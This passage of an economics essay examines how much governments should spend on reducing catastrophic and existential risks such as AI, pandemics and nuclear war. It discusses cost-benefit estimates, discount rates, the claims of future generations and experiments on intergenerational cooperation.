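Jones calls the baseline "selfish" because it gives no weight to later generations. Increasing V accounts for them. If people today cared about one future generation, as large as the present one, and valued each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, V would triple. Optimal spending would then rise from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. In the simulations, the same change raises the average from 8.1 to 18.4 percent and cuts the share of runs with no spending to 15 percent.

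In the model, however, when one person gives up a dollar, all the others do too, and the combined sum lowers the risk. A purely selfish American deciding alone would pay almost nothing, like the households behind the levee. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the model, points out that Jones never says who would do the spending. She suggests the natural reading is that each government pays on behalf of its citizens in proportion to its GDP. Jones's figures therefore show what living people could gain from an agreement binding them all to pay.

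Self-interest can also favour taking the risk. A 2024 paper by Jones considers an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. People whose enjoyment of extra consumption fades slowly would accept a 33 percent chance. With more realistic preferences, the limit falls to 2 percent or less, because rich people gain little from consuming more but lose a lot by dying. If the AI also cured enough disease to halve death rates, even these cautious people would accept a 25 percent chance, since someone who expects to die of cancer has less to lose. The 2025 model leaves out this trade-off because it takes AI development as given. Research that makes AI safer without delaying it gives up none of the cures, whereas a ten-year pause could greatly harm people alive today by delaying them.

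### Would the American government's own test pay for it?

Shulman and Thornley check whether the United States should fund a list of measures against global catastrophe under the cost-benefit rules it already applies. They count only American lives. They define a *global catastrophe* as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, whether or not it causes extinction.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" uses Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 17 percent over the century, or 1.85 percent per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying from one in the next decade, around ten times the chance of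 dying in a car accident.

The list includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a network that monitors wastewater for unfamiliar genetic material, research on AI safety, and taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert. Together the items would cost $319.6 billion over ten years, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. They judge that the whole list would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, a little over a twentieth of the total risk.

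The rest is arithmetic:

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the chance of catastrophe lowers each American's chance of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, that comes to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even though Shulman and Thornley chose the lowest official value of a statistical life and the highest official discount rate. They also assumed that the government pays the whole cost at the start of the decade and that the whole benefit arrives at the end.

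About 80 percent of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people already alive in 2025. Their share of the benefit is worth about $517 billion, enough for the listed measures to pass a cost-benefit test even if nobody else is counted. Most of the remaining fifth belongs to children born between 2025 and 2035. The calculation excludes the generations who would have lived later.

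Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the effect. With that figure, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. If the effect stayed at 0.1 points and only the VSL and discount rate changed, the benefit would be about 4 times the cost.

If these inputs are right, the benefit to Americans alive today justifies the United States paying for the listed measures, even if other countries contribute nothing and future generations are not counted. The case is much weaker for a smaller or poorer country. Other countries' help matters more when measures are expensive. If a further 0.1-point cut in risk cost $1 trillion, the cautious figures would not justify the United States paying for it alone, but a coalition that shared the cost should pay for it.

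### The last dollar

Ord objected that a list can pass the test as a whole while much of it fails. Suppose half of the $400 billion reduces risk by 0.08 percentage points and the other half by 0.02. On the cautious figures, the first $200 billion produces benefits of about $517 billion, but the second produces only $129 billion. A government following the rules should fund only the first half. Because average benefits only just exceed costs, Ord expected a standard cost-benefit test to support a considerably smaller programme. He also noted that officials with limited time may not bother with something that barely passes.

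The way the budget is divided gives good reason to expect that a dollar buys more safety against some risks than others. Biological threats take about $300 billion of the itemised $319.6 billion, mostly for the wastewater network and ten years of the Biden administration's pandemic plan. AI gets up to $10 billion, about 3 percent of the money, although it makes up more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates.

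The objection is much less serious under the more generous assumptions, where even the weaker half in this example would return about $1.6 trillion. Whether the last dollar is worth spending therefore depends largely on whether the list lowers the risk by 0.1 or 0.5 points.

### How much of this is guesswork?

All the estimates of risk rest on judgement. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, gives several reasons for caution, including that people tend to push small probabilities towards the middle of the scale and that their answers depend on how a question is framed. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who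 complained that many of the survey's questions take the point of view of people worried about extinction. Jones uses a baseline of 1 percent, which is low enough to allow for considerable exaggeration in the survey answers.

The risk of nuclear war has a longer record but is not much easier to estimate. Shulman and Thornley cite one estimate that puts the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, arising from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, at 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, a 25-fold range.

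The effect of spending is even less certain. To explain the 0.1-point figure, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, differing in whatever we are unsure about. They claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in every thousand. This thought experiment clarifies the claim but is not evidence for it. With their less cautious VSL and discount rate, the measures would need to prevent a catastrophe in only one world in four thousand to break even.

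Spending on mitigation could also increase the risk. A reader commenting on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold) observed that many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. Jones's formula does not allow for spending that increases risk, because δ(x) can only fall as x rises. Lashkari adds that most proposals for making AI safer also affect how fast AI develops, so mitigation is hard to treat as a separate expense. In Leigh's terms, money for alignment research might raise A as well as D, by making the product more useful.

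The value of a statistical life (VSL) is hard to apply to extinction risk because it is estimated from people who face small risks while everyone around them survives. A worker who wants $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death might pay much less than $100,000 to remove a 1 percent risk, because few people have $100,000 to spare. Jones's model partly accounts for this by assuming that each extra dollar is harder to give up as spending rises.

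It is harder to value survival when everyone would die together. Chevalier and Lashkari both question whether extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. A parent might pay far more to avoid a disaster that would also kill their children, while other people may mind death less if nobody is left to grieve. Wage data can't settle this because no employer offers extra pay for accepting a risk of human extinction.

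Some health officials value life by the year instead. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, the benefit in Shulman and Thornley's cautious case is $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American analysts often cite, the benefit would be about half as large, and the list of measures as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley reply that this threshold dates from the 1990s and has never been updated for inflation, and they believe many of the individual measures would pass anyway.

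Their best-supported argument barely depends on the risk of extinction. One estimate from 2020 put the cost of COVID to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures on the list would cost about $30 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the measures would roughly break even if they prevented one in five. That margin is narrow, but the argument rests on a disaster that actually happened, and the 2020 estimate assumed 625,000 American deaths, while the confirmed total later passed 1.2 million.

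### What governments and companies spend

The gap between capability and defence looks largest in AI. Goldman Sachs expects about $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States. The bank starts with capital spending by the largest American data-centre operators, adds spending by private companies and firms abroad, and adjusts for spending unrelated to AI.

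Smaller published totals for AI spending often measure something else. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. Such figures can leave out most of what the technology giants spend. For example, Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) counts venture capital, private equity deals and acquisitions, but excludes companies' internal research, their capital spending and all publicly traded firms. Stanford HAI also reports that the US government committed a total of about $20.4 billion to contracts and grants for all kinds of AI from 2013 to 2024.

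Spending on AI safety is harder to count, and in July 2025 Jones still listed its size as an open question. A company that trains a model to follow instructions is doing safety research and product development at once, so the total depends on which work is counted as safety. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) repeats an estimate by Growiec and Prettner that about $50 million went towards reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. The field has grown since then, but even if spending had grown a hundredfold, to $5 billion, it would be only 0.5 percent of the investment that Goldman Sachs expects this year.

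It would also be far below what Jones recommends. Gilson (2026), in a Stanford profile of Jones, puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The 8.1 percent average from the simulations would be about $2.5 trillion a year, well over twice the world's investment in AI. Nobody has drawn up a list of useful safety projects on that scale, but part of the cost could be lost income. Jones counts the 4 percent of GDP that Americans gave up through reduced activity during the pandemic as spending, and deliberately slowing AI development would be a similar expense.

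For pandemics, the Biden administration's 2023 budget asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years. The request shows what officials thought necessary, not what the country spent. Shulman and Thornley's wastewater network would cost $18.4 billion to build and $10.4 billion a year to run.

The budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, has been tiny by comparison. Ord's 2020 book put it at $1.4 million a year and recommended $80 million. That budget covers the treaty's own staff and meetings, not what member countries spend on defending themselves against disease. Ord also estimated that the world spent less than a thousandth of 1 percent of its income on reducing existential risks, which was less than it spent on ice cream. His 2020 estimate predates most of the recent growth in AI and should not be taken as current.

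Spending on planetary defence, which means finding asteroids and learning to deflect them, is better documented. Chevalier puts American spending at roughly $300 million in 2025 and less than $2 billion over the ten years to 2024. The ten-year total includes a 2022 mission that deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Europe's follow-up mission, Hera, cost about $398 million over several years. Together, NASA and the European Space Agency appear to account for nearly all the world's spending on planetary defence.

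Chevalier used these figures to calculate the value of life implied by the spending. She estimated that American efforts had halved a risk of about 2.4 in a million a year, at a total cost she generously put at $3 billion. Over ten years and across 340 million people, that saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's benchmark for the value of a life is $7.5 million.

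Her calculation treats an asteroid that hits one American city as if it killed the whole population. Leaving out those smaller strikes raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, while counting more than ten years of protection would lower it. Either way, the United States seems to pay much less to prevent extinction than to prevent road deaths, and a lack of public interest does not obviously explain this. In a 2023 poll, 60 percent of Americans said that asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and 9 percent opposed it.

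The asteroid budget also gives a rough yardstick for spending on AI risk. The yearly chance of an asteroid strike that might end civilisation is about 1 in 700,000. Jones's figure for AI, a 1 percent risk over ten years, is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 700 times as high. If a dollar reduced both risks by the same proportion, matching the asteroid programme would mean spending about $210 billion a year on AI risk. But a dollar probably reduces asteroid risk by a much larger proportion, because engineers know what to build. Chevalier notes that in 2025 the US government kept its planetary defence budget for the following year but cut its spending on AI risk.

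Americans pay property and casualty insurers about $0.9 trillion a year, roughly 3,000 times what their government spends on planetary defence. Climate change is a more revealing comparison because, as with extinction, much of the benefit of preventing it goes to foreigners and later generations. Lashkari estimates that the United States spends roughly 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on climate change. Some of that money buys cheaper power and cleaner air at home, but it still shows that a country can spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on a danger it shares with the rest of the world.

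## Why future generations cannot pay for their own protection

People who live near a dangerous chemical plant can vote out the council that licensed it, bargain with the owner, buy the site, sue after a leak or offer to pay for better valves. Someone who will be born in 2150 can do none of this about a danger that exists today.

People who do not exist yet cannot vote or bargain with the living. They have no money, so no company can sell them protection or insurance. They also cannot directly compensate people alive today for protecting them, because nobody can send goods back in time. Extinction would leave no plaintiffs or courts, and the people it prevented from existing would never have a claim. The threat of lawsuits is therefore weaker here than for harms such as buried toxic waste, where a company may take care now because victims can sue decades later.

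Markets sometimes give people a reason to invest in ways that benefit those not yet born. Rangel (2003), in *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, describes shareholders who invest to increase a company's future profits, even if they will die before the profits arrive, because their shares will sell for more today. A country club can work the same way if members can sell their memberships, since a better golf course raises their price.

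Both solutions require newcomers to pay for entry. Nobody can charge people for being born into a world that earlier generations kept safe, so the living cannot sell survival to future generations.

Future people's interests therefore count only as far as living people care about them. Living people do care about those who come after them. Broome and Foley (2016) point out in *A World Climate Bank* that most people with wealth leave some of it behind, although they could spend it all by buying an annuity (an income that stops at death). But they usually leave it to children and grandchildren, and rarely to strangers three centuries away. Even people who care about those strangers can free-ride on other donors.

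### What their interests would add to the budget

In the spending formula from the last section, V is the wellbeing survivors can expect from the rest of their own lives. Jones replaces V with V + W_F, where W_F is the value people today place on the welfare of all future generations. Counting one future generation nearly doubles optimal yearly spending, to 29.5 percent of GDP.

The justified budget grows more slowly than the number of future generations counted. With the other baseline figures unchanged, ten such generations would justify spending about 49 percent of GDP, and a hundred would justify about 68 percent. The growth is slow because, in this model, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and each extra dollar is harder to give up than the one before.

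Counting future generations changes the best budget most for people who think the risk is small. If the risk from AI is 0.2 percent, people who care only about themselves should spend nothing to reduce it, but counting one future generation raises the best budget to about 12 percent of GDP a year.

The formula cannot say how large W_F ought to be. That depends mostly on whether people who never come to exist lose anything.

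### Do people who never exist lose anything?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. With 8 billion people alive, 7.92 billion would die in the second outcome and only 80 million more in the third. Yet Parfit thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was much greater than the difference between the first and second, because the Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years and survivors could eventually rebuild.

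This is the total view, and it makes W_F enormous if each future life would be worth living. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, borrow an estimate of 10²⁴ expected future lives, or more than a hundred trillion for every person alive today.

One argument for the person-affecting view is that a loss must be a loss to someone. Few people grieve for the billions who would have existed if every couple in history had had one more child. Another argument is that the total view implies that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes, a conclusion Parfit called repugnant.

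Future people also compete with living people for resources. Buchanan (2011), in *What Kind of Environment Do We Owe Future Generations?*, calls the philosophical case for strong duties to future generations surprisingly tentative, and notes that bringing more people into existence creates a claim on resources that could have reduced the suffering of people already alive.

The best argument against a strict person-affecting view starts from the fact that large policies change where people live and whom they meet, and therefore which children are born. Suppose a government adopts an energy policy that ruins the climate of 2200. The people alive then can't complain that the policy made them worse off, because under a different policy they would never have been born. Most people still think the government did something wrong, so harm to particular individuals can't be all that matters.

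That argument supports caring how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, but it does not show that there ought to be any future people. Someone could accept it and still think that it would be no loss to anyone if no people existed in 2200.

The person-affecting view still counts some people who are not yet born. Someone born in 2040 and killed by an engineered pandemic in 2060 is a victim on any view, though they have no say in today's laboratory rules. But the view counts only people whom the catastrophe would kill. This makes W_F fairly small and removes most of the intergenerational externality, which on the total view is by far the largest part of the wedge.

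### Discounting lives

A high discount rate makes this disagreement almost irrelevant. At 5 percent a year, the weight of one life today compared with one life in 500 years is:

1.05⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 billion

At this discount rate, one person now counts for more than 39 billion people in the 2520s. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture points out that, by the same arithmetic, Christopher Columbus would be worth more than everybody alive today. If a population of constant size survived forever, everything after the first hundred years would make up less than 1 percent of its discounted value. Someone who fully accepted the total view could therefore still reach nearly the same budget as someone who cared only about the next century.

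Some good reasons for discounting do not apply to lives. Future people will probably be richer, so an extra $100 will do less for them than it would for us. This is a reason to discount their money, but not their deaths. As Alexandrie and Eden note, an economist can discount future consumption heavily and still give future wellbeing its full weight.

A better argument for discounting the future is that people do prefer the present, and a democratic government should respect what its citizens want. But it is hard to decide which preference to respect. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33 percent a year on average, whereas economists usually use about 5 percent in models of the whole economy. At 33 percent, one life today would outweigh 17 lives ten years from now, and hardly any voter would defend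 that. Impatience about one's own money also seems a poor guide to how much other people's lives should count.

Discounting also limits how much the living can be asked to sacrifice for future generations. If 10²⁴ future lives count in full, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is worth as much as saving a trillion lives, which would justify almost any sacrifice today. People who find that absurd have some reason to want a discount rate above zero. But a rate chosen to avoid this conclusion leads to other absurd ones, such as the one about Columbus.

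The case against discounting future lives is that a person's date of birth is a poor reason to count them for less. Someone who dies of plague in 2526 suffers as much as someone who dies of it in 2026. Small differences in the discount rate also have enormous effects over long periods, and economists disagree widely about the rate even for ordinary goods. Broome and Foley contrast economist William Nordhaus's figure of about 6 percent for the risk-free interest rate with the 1.25 percent social discount rate of the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change. Over 500 years, one unit of value today is worth about 4.5 trillion later units at the first rate and about 500 at the second.

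Even the strictest believer in treating generations equally accepts one reason for discounting the future, which is that future people may never exist because humanity may die out first.

### The paradox of doom

In Growiec and Prettner's model, people are impatient for only two reasons. Each year, a person faces a chance m of dying individually and a chance M of dying along with everybody else. A selfish person does not care which of the two happens, and so discounts future wellbeing by roughly m + M per year.

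People who care about their families discount the future less than people who care only about themselves. If each death in a family is matched by a birth, someone will be there to enjoy whatever its members put aside. The discount rate then falls to the extinction risk, M, because having children is a hedge against one's own death but not against extinction.

Suppose m is 1 percent a year and people come to believe that M is 2 percent instead of 0.2 percent. The selfish person's discount rate rises from about 1.2 to 3 percent, while the family-minded person's rises tenfold, from 0.2 to 2 percent. For the family-minded person, a benefit thirty years away drops from 94 percent of its full value to about 55 percent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the more people fear extinction, the less they will invest in avoiding it. They call this a paradox and allow one exception, when people believe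 that a particular measure will work.

The exception is broader than it seems, because mitigation is meant to lower M and few people would fund a measure they expected to fail. The model only calculates discount rates and includes no decision about prevention, so the paradox is an inference from it. In Jones's model, which does include that decision, doubling the baseline risk raises the best budget by almost half.

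The paradox is more convincing for investments that take decades to produce benefits, such as training a generation of safety researchers. Even then, the effect is small unless the perceived risk is high. Ord's risk estimate would raise a 5 percent discount rate only to about 5.2 percent.

The paradox also cannot explain much of today's neglect. Growiec and Prettner say that governments behave as if M were close to zero, and a risk that officials ignore cannot make them impatient. The paradox is a prediction about what might happen if officials stopped ignoring the risk, and nobody has tested that prediction yet.

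### When high risk makes safety worth less

*High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about impatience. It grants the total view and applies no discount rate. Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century, and assume that neither ever changes. The expected value of the future is then:

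v × (1 − r)/r

Suppose the risk of extinction in each century is r and a century is worth v. If r is 20 percent, the future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1 percent, it is worth almost a thousand. A measure that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, and leaves later risk unchanged, is worth f × v whatever r is, so even removing all of this century's risk is worth just one century. Halving the risk from 20 to 10 percent is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2 to 1 percent, because the larger cut protects a future that is likely to be shorter.

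If the yearly risk of extinction is constant, humanity's expected survival time in years is 1 divided by that risk. Permanently cutting the risk from 2 to 1 percent therefore raises expected survival from 50 years to 100, while permanently cutting it from 20 to 19 percent raises expected survival from 5 years to about 5.26, a gain of roughly three months.

All of this depends on the danger lasting forever. Many people who worry about extinction believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will be very low. The table shows how much a one-point cut in risk adds to expected survival under different assumptions.

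| What the one-point cut does | Risk falls from 2% to 1% | Risk falls from 20% to 19% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the risk in every future year | 50 years | about 3 months |
| Lowers it this year only, and the old risk then returns | 6 months | about 18 days |
| Lowers it this year only, and the risk is 0.1% a year from then on | 10 years | 10 years |

In the last row, surviving this year gives humanity another thousand years on average. Lowering this year's extinction risk by one percentage point therefore adds an average of ten years, and this gain no longer depends on the starting level of risk.

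This works only if the dangerous period is short. If a risk of 20 percent a year lasts for ten years instead of one, the gain drops from ten years to about 1.4, because humanity would probably die out in one of the other nine years. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of death every day. The one who faces it for a weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, while the one who faces it for a year would do better to enjoy the time left.

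Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall quickly enough. If new technology has made the present dangerous, later technology could make the future more dangerous. One hopeful theory is that richer societies will buy more safety, as they have often paid to reduce pollution. Thorstad considers this the best argument for a time of perils but objects that it depends on consumption being the source of the danger. Engineered viruses and advanced AI come from technical progress, which would continue even if people consumed less.

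The paper sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period known as the time of perils. Forum readers of Harris (2023), *Summary*, a plain account of the paper, thought this was a serious gap. One called AI the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another asked what could plausibly keep killing 10 percent of civilisations every century once they had mastered every technology and built defences against each known threat. A third replied that expecting AI to push all risks close to zero forever was wishful thinking.

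Uncertainty about the yearly risk of extinction favours optimistic estimates of how long humanity will survive, because the lower risk estimates add the most to the average survival time. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, considers someone who finds two estimates of the yearly risk equally believable, one ten times the other. If they are 0.1 and 0.01 percent, expected survival is 1,000 years on the first and 10,000 on the second, which averages to 5,500 years. That equals the expected survival under a constant risk of about 0.018 percent, which is much closer to the lower estimate.

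Reducing this century's extinction risk is worth much more if the danger is temporary. On Thorstad's figures, cutting the risk from 20 to 18 percent is worth 0.1 centuries of human existence if the danger is permanent, but 16 centuries if it lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1 percent a century. Someone who thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the danger is temporary should value the cut at about 1.7 centuries, seventeen times as much as someone who is sure it is permanent.

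Thorstad's argument is therefore strong against anyone who is sure that the risk is high and will stay high, and weaker against everyone else. It does not weaken the case for protecting people alive today. Cutting this year's extinction risk by one percentage point saves 80 million of today's 8 billion people on average, whether the risk falls from 20 to 19 percent or from 2 to 1 percent.

### Would a smaller catastrophe be just as bad for the future?

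Parfit's comparison assumes that humanity would recover from a catastrophe that left survivors. Alexandrie and Eden check this assumption against three standard theories of why people have children.

The oldest theory is Thomas Malthus's, in which land and other natural resources limit the population. If half of humanity died, the survivors would have twice as much land each. They would grow richer and have larger families until the population recovered. On this theory, extinction is uniquely bad for the future because it leaves no survivors to rebuild the population.

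In another theory, social norms determine family size. Survivors of a catastrophe would keep having the number of children they consider normal, so a population cut in half would stay at half of what it would have been. In the third theory, the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh the joy of children against their cost. A shortage of workers raises wages, so parents give up more income for each hour of childcare and may have fewer children. Using standard figures, Alexandrie and Eden find that the population partly recovers from a loss of less than about 13 percent, but a larger loss grows over time.

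One measure of the importance of preventing a disaster is the share of long-run lives that would be lost divided by the share of present lives that would be lost. Extinction scores 1, because both shares are 100 percent. A war that killed half of humanity would score close to 0 if the population recovered and 1 if it never did. If the war also destroyed half of all factories and buildings, wages would stay about the same, so people would have no reason to have larger families under economic theories that link family size to wages.

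To show where this could lead, Alexandrie and Eden consider a deliberately unusual charity. It spends $5,000 on malaria nets to save a life, then adds $40,000 of capital so that the extra person doesn't leave others with less. If this permanently enlarges the population and the future holds 10²⁴ lives, $100 adds about 275 billion lives, compared with an earlier estimate of 200 million per $100 spent on biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the result literally, because it assumes that today's family economics will hold forever.

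That is a lot to assume about a million years. The comparison also assumes that governments have already funded protection against every danger to the point where the last dollar spent on each does equal good for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit figures suggest that the American government has not done this.

The work weakens the idea that future generations have a special interest in preventing extinction and only a small one in preventing lesser disasters. If populations do not recover, future people, who cannot vote today, also have much to lose from a large nuclear war that leaves survivors, and living voters will undervalue preventing it too.

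### Sending them the bill

Broome and Foley argue that future people, who would gain so much from our caution, can pay for it, at least in the case of climate change. They use a story about two islands to explain how.

If factories on Windward Island send smog over Leeward Island, the Leeward Islanders could normally pay their neighbours to pollute less, and both would be better off. But if the wind is so strong that nothing can travel back to Windward, they have no way to pay. Future generations seem to be in a similar position, because they cannot send payment back in time to the people whose actions affect them.

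Broome and Foley add that the Windward Islanders regularly float presents down to Leeward, and could keep some of them in return for cutting the smog. The living are in the same position, because they leave their descendants roads, cities and factories as well as dangers. They can spend less on roads and more on safety without lowering their own standard of living, and their descendants would then inherit fewer roads but have a better chance of being alive.

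Governments can make this switch by borrowing. Suppose the United States borrowed $400 billion, the cost Shulman and Thornley assumed for their list of measures, at 3 percent interest after inflation. The interest would be $12 billion a year. In 2060, taxpayers would be paying it to bondholders, and anyone under about 34 in either group has not been born yet.

If bonds fund protection, the lenders are people alive now, and when the debt falls due some future people will pay other future people. Broome and Foley say that this is "not literally borrowing from the future". Future generations as a whole pay only by inheriting less capital, because the bonds raise interest rates and draw savings away from private investment.

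In some ways, this scheme suits extinction risk better than climate change. A bondholder who dies in the catastrophe loses nothing by not being repaid, so the danger itself should not make these bonds harder to sell than others. The loans could also be shorter, because a vaccine programme starts to protect people within a few years, while climate damage unfolds over 200 to 400 years. For climate change, Broome and Foley want an international bank that could issue 300-year bonds, although markets treat 50 years as long-term.

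The scheme is limited because the living can hold back only what they would otherwise have passed on. If they would have left only the by-products of looking after themselves, such as new knowledge, they would have nothing to hold back. Because generations overlap, they could still collect through larger pensions, with the young paying the old now and recovering the cost later from people not yet born. But that works only as long as each new generation agrees to pay.

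Charging future generations for their own protection may also be unfair. Broome and Foley accept that paying someone to stop harming you does not make the harm just, and the same objection applies to charging people for not being wiped out. Nor would leaving them a debt ensure that the money was spent on protecting them. Rangel observes that a generation able to bill its successors could take their money and invest nothing for them.

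Gustaf Arrhenius, a philosopher of population ethics, disputes the claim that nobody loses. In a published response (*A World Climate Bank*), he objects that economists define efficiency for a fixed set of people, whereas climate policy changes who will live and how many. Leaving the same total resources to a much larger population could leave each person miserable. Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, concedes that the usual notions of efficiency fail in this case and offers a new one with less practical significance.

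Extinction is the extreme case of this problem because in one of the two outcomes there are no future people to compare. On the total view, our caution benefits people in 2200 by making their lives possible, and a modest tax on them seems a fair price for that. Existing is not a benefit to them on a strict person-affecting view, so it is hard to say what they would owe us for.

The philosopher Rob Lawlor argues that the promise of a climate policy without sacrifice rests on questionable assumptions and could harm both present and future people. Arrhenius adds that reformers have never needed everyone's agreement. Universal suffrage came about because enough powerful people supported it, even though others stood to lose.

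Rangel looks for a way to make the payment depend on good behaviour. In his model, each middle-aged generation decides how much to give the elderly and how much to invest in later generations. If investing is the only decision, a selfish generation invests nothing. But suppose that supporting the elderly costs each worker $60,000 over a lifetime and earns the worker a pension worth $100,000, for a net gain of $40,000. If the young refuse to support anyone who failed to invest in later generations, the worker will invest up to $40,000 to keep the pension.

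A selfish generation invests only to secure its pension, so it would pay no more to prevent extinction than to preserve a park. Cheap projects are therefore more likely to go ahead than expensive ones that would do far more good. The model also has outcomes in which nobody invests, and it does not predict which outcome a society will reach. If the law guarantees pensions whatever happens, a selfish generation no longer has a reason to invest.

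Prevention is especially hard to enforce through pensions. The young would have to judge whether their parents had spent enough on preventing a catastrophe that did not happen, and cut their parents' pensions if they had not. No electorate seems likely to cut pensions because retirees had neglected an asteroid survey.

The problem disappears in one version of Rangel's model, in which parents care about their children's overall wellbeing as they do about their own, and expect their children to feel the same about the next generation. A family then behaves like one person who lives forever, and no pension or bond is needed. Rangel thinks the evidence suggests a narrower concern, in which parents want their descendants to have particular things, such as an education or clean air. Such parents would pay for some protection, but less than their descendants would want.

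## Attempts to represent future generations

Future people cannot vote, pay or bargain, so someone alive has to act for them. Researchers have used games to test whether voters, or a person told to speak for future generations, will do so. Several governments have created offices to represent future generations.

### Letting a majority decide

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues recruited Americans online and put them in groups of five, with each group representing a generation. The first group shared a pool of 100 units, worth money, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80 percent chance of another.

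A selfish player should always take 20 units, but a chain of groups that each took 50 would earn 250 on average (50 divided by 0.2), compared with 100 if the first group took everything.

When players chose alone, 68 percent took no more than their fair share of 10. Even so, only 4 of the 18 pools that had a second generation were still full when it arrived, and none lasted to the fourth. In another 20 pools, the five players voted by each proposing an amount, and all received the middle proposal (the median). All 20 of these pools lasted until their games ended.

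Most of this is arithmetic. Suppose every player takes either 10 or 20, and 68 percent take 10. Without a vote, the pool survives only if all five players take 10, which has a probability of 0.68⁵, or about 15 percent. With a vote, three are enough, which raises the probability to about 81 percent. Voting also raised the share who took 10 to 88 percent, perhaps because nobody had to fear giving up money for a pool that someone else would empty. At that share, the pool has an almost 99 percent chance of surviving with a vote.

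The vote has to bind everyone to protect the pool. In one version, it bound three members and left the other two free to take what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' choices to simulate 10,000 pools, and only 1.5 percent lasted fifteen generations under this version, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound all five members.

It also needs a majority already willing to make a sacrifice. When the benefits of restraint go to the players themselves, even selfish people vote for it, because they gain if everybody holds back. Here the benefits went to others, so a selfish majority would have voted to empty the pool. Pools were also less likely to survive when players had to give up more. Each 10-unit cut in the safe limit lowered a pool's chance of surviving by about 15 percentage points.

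Later experiments found similar results. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, ran the game with 415 people and a limit of 40 units. Groups left enough for the pool to refill 16.7 percent of the time without a vote and 87.5 percent of the time with one. When players knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50, the figures were 23.1 and 84.6 percent. This uncertainty is closer to the situation with extinction, where nobody knows how much danger is too much.

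In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) moved the game into a laboratory and gave each player €10. Without a vote, 5 of 17 chains reached the second generation and none reached the fourth. When players could pay to cut other group members' earnings, 3 of 18 chains reached the fourth. Peer punishment therefore helps, but it seems to be a poor substitute for a binding decision.

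Hauser and colleagues also found that more democratic countries score higher on an index of sustainable energy policy, after controlling for income and corruption. This is weak evidence of generosity towards later generations, because the current citizens of those countries also benefit from the energy and cleaner air.

### Paying for oak trees

*People don't put a high value on climate protection* (Max Planck Society, 2013) describes an experiment by Jennifer Jacquet, Manfred Milinski and colleagues on how people cooperate when the reward is further in the future. Players in groups of six received €40 each and decided over ten rounds how much to put into a climate fund, which paid for an advertising campaign. If a group raised €120, each member earned another €45. If it fell short, its members had a 90 percent chance of losing that reward. Some groups would get the €45 in cash the next day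 and others seven weeks later. For the remaining groups, the experimenters would spend the money on planting oak trees.

| Reward for reaching the target | Groups that reached €120 | Average raised per group |
|---|---|---|
| Cash the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| Cash after seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| Oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

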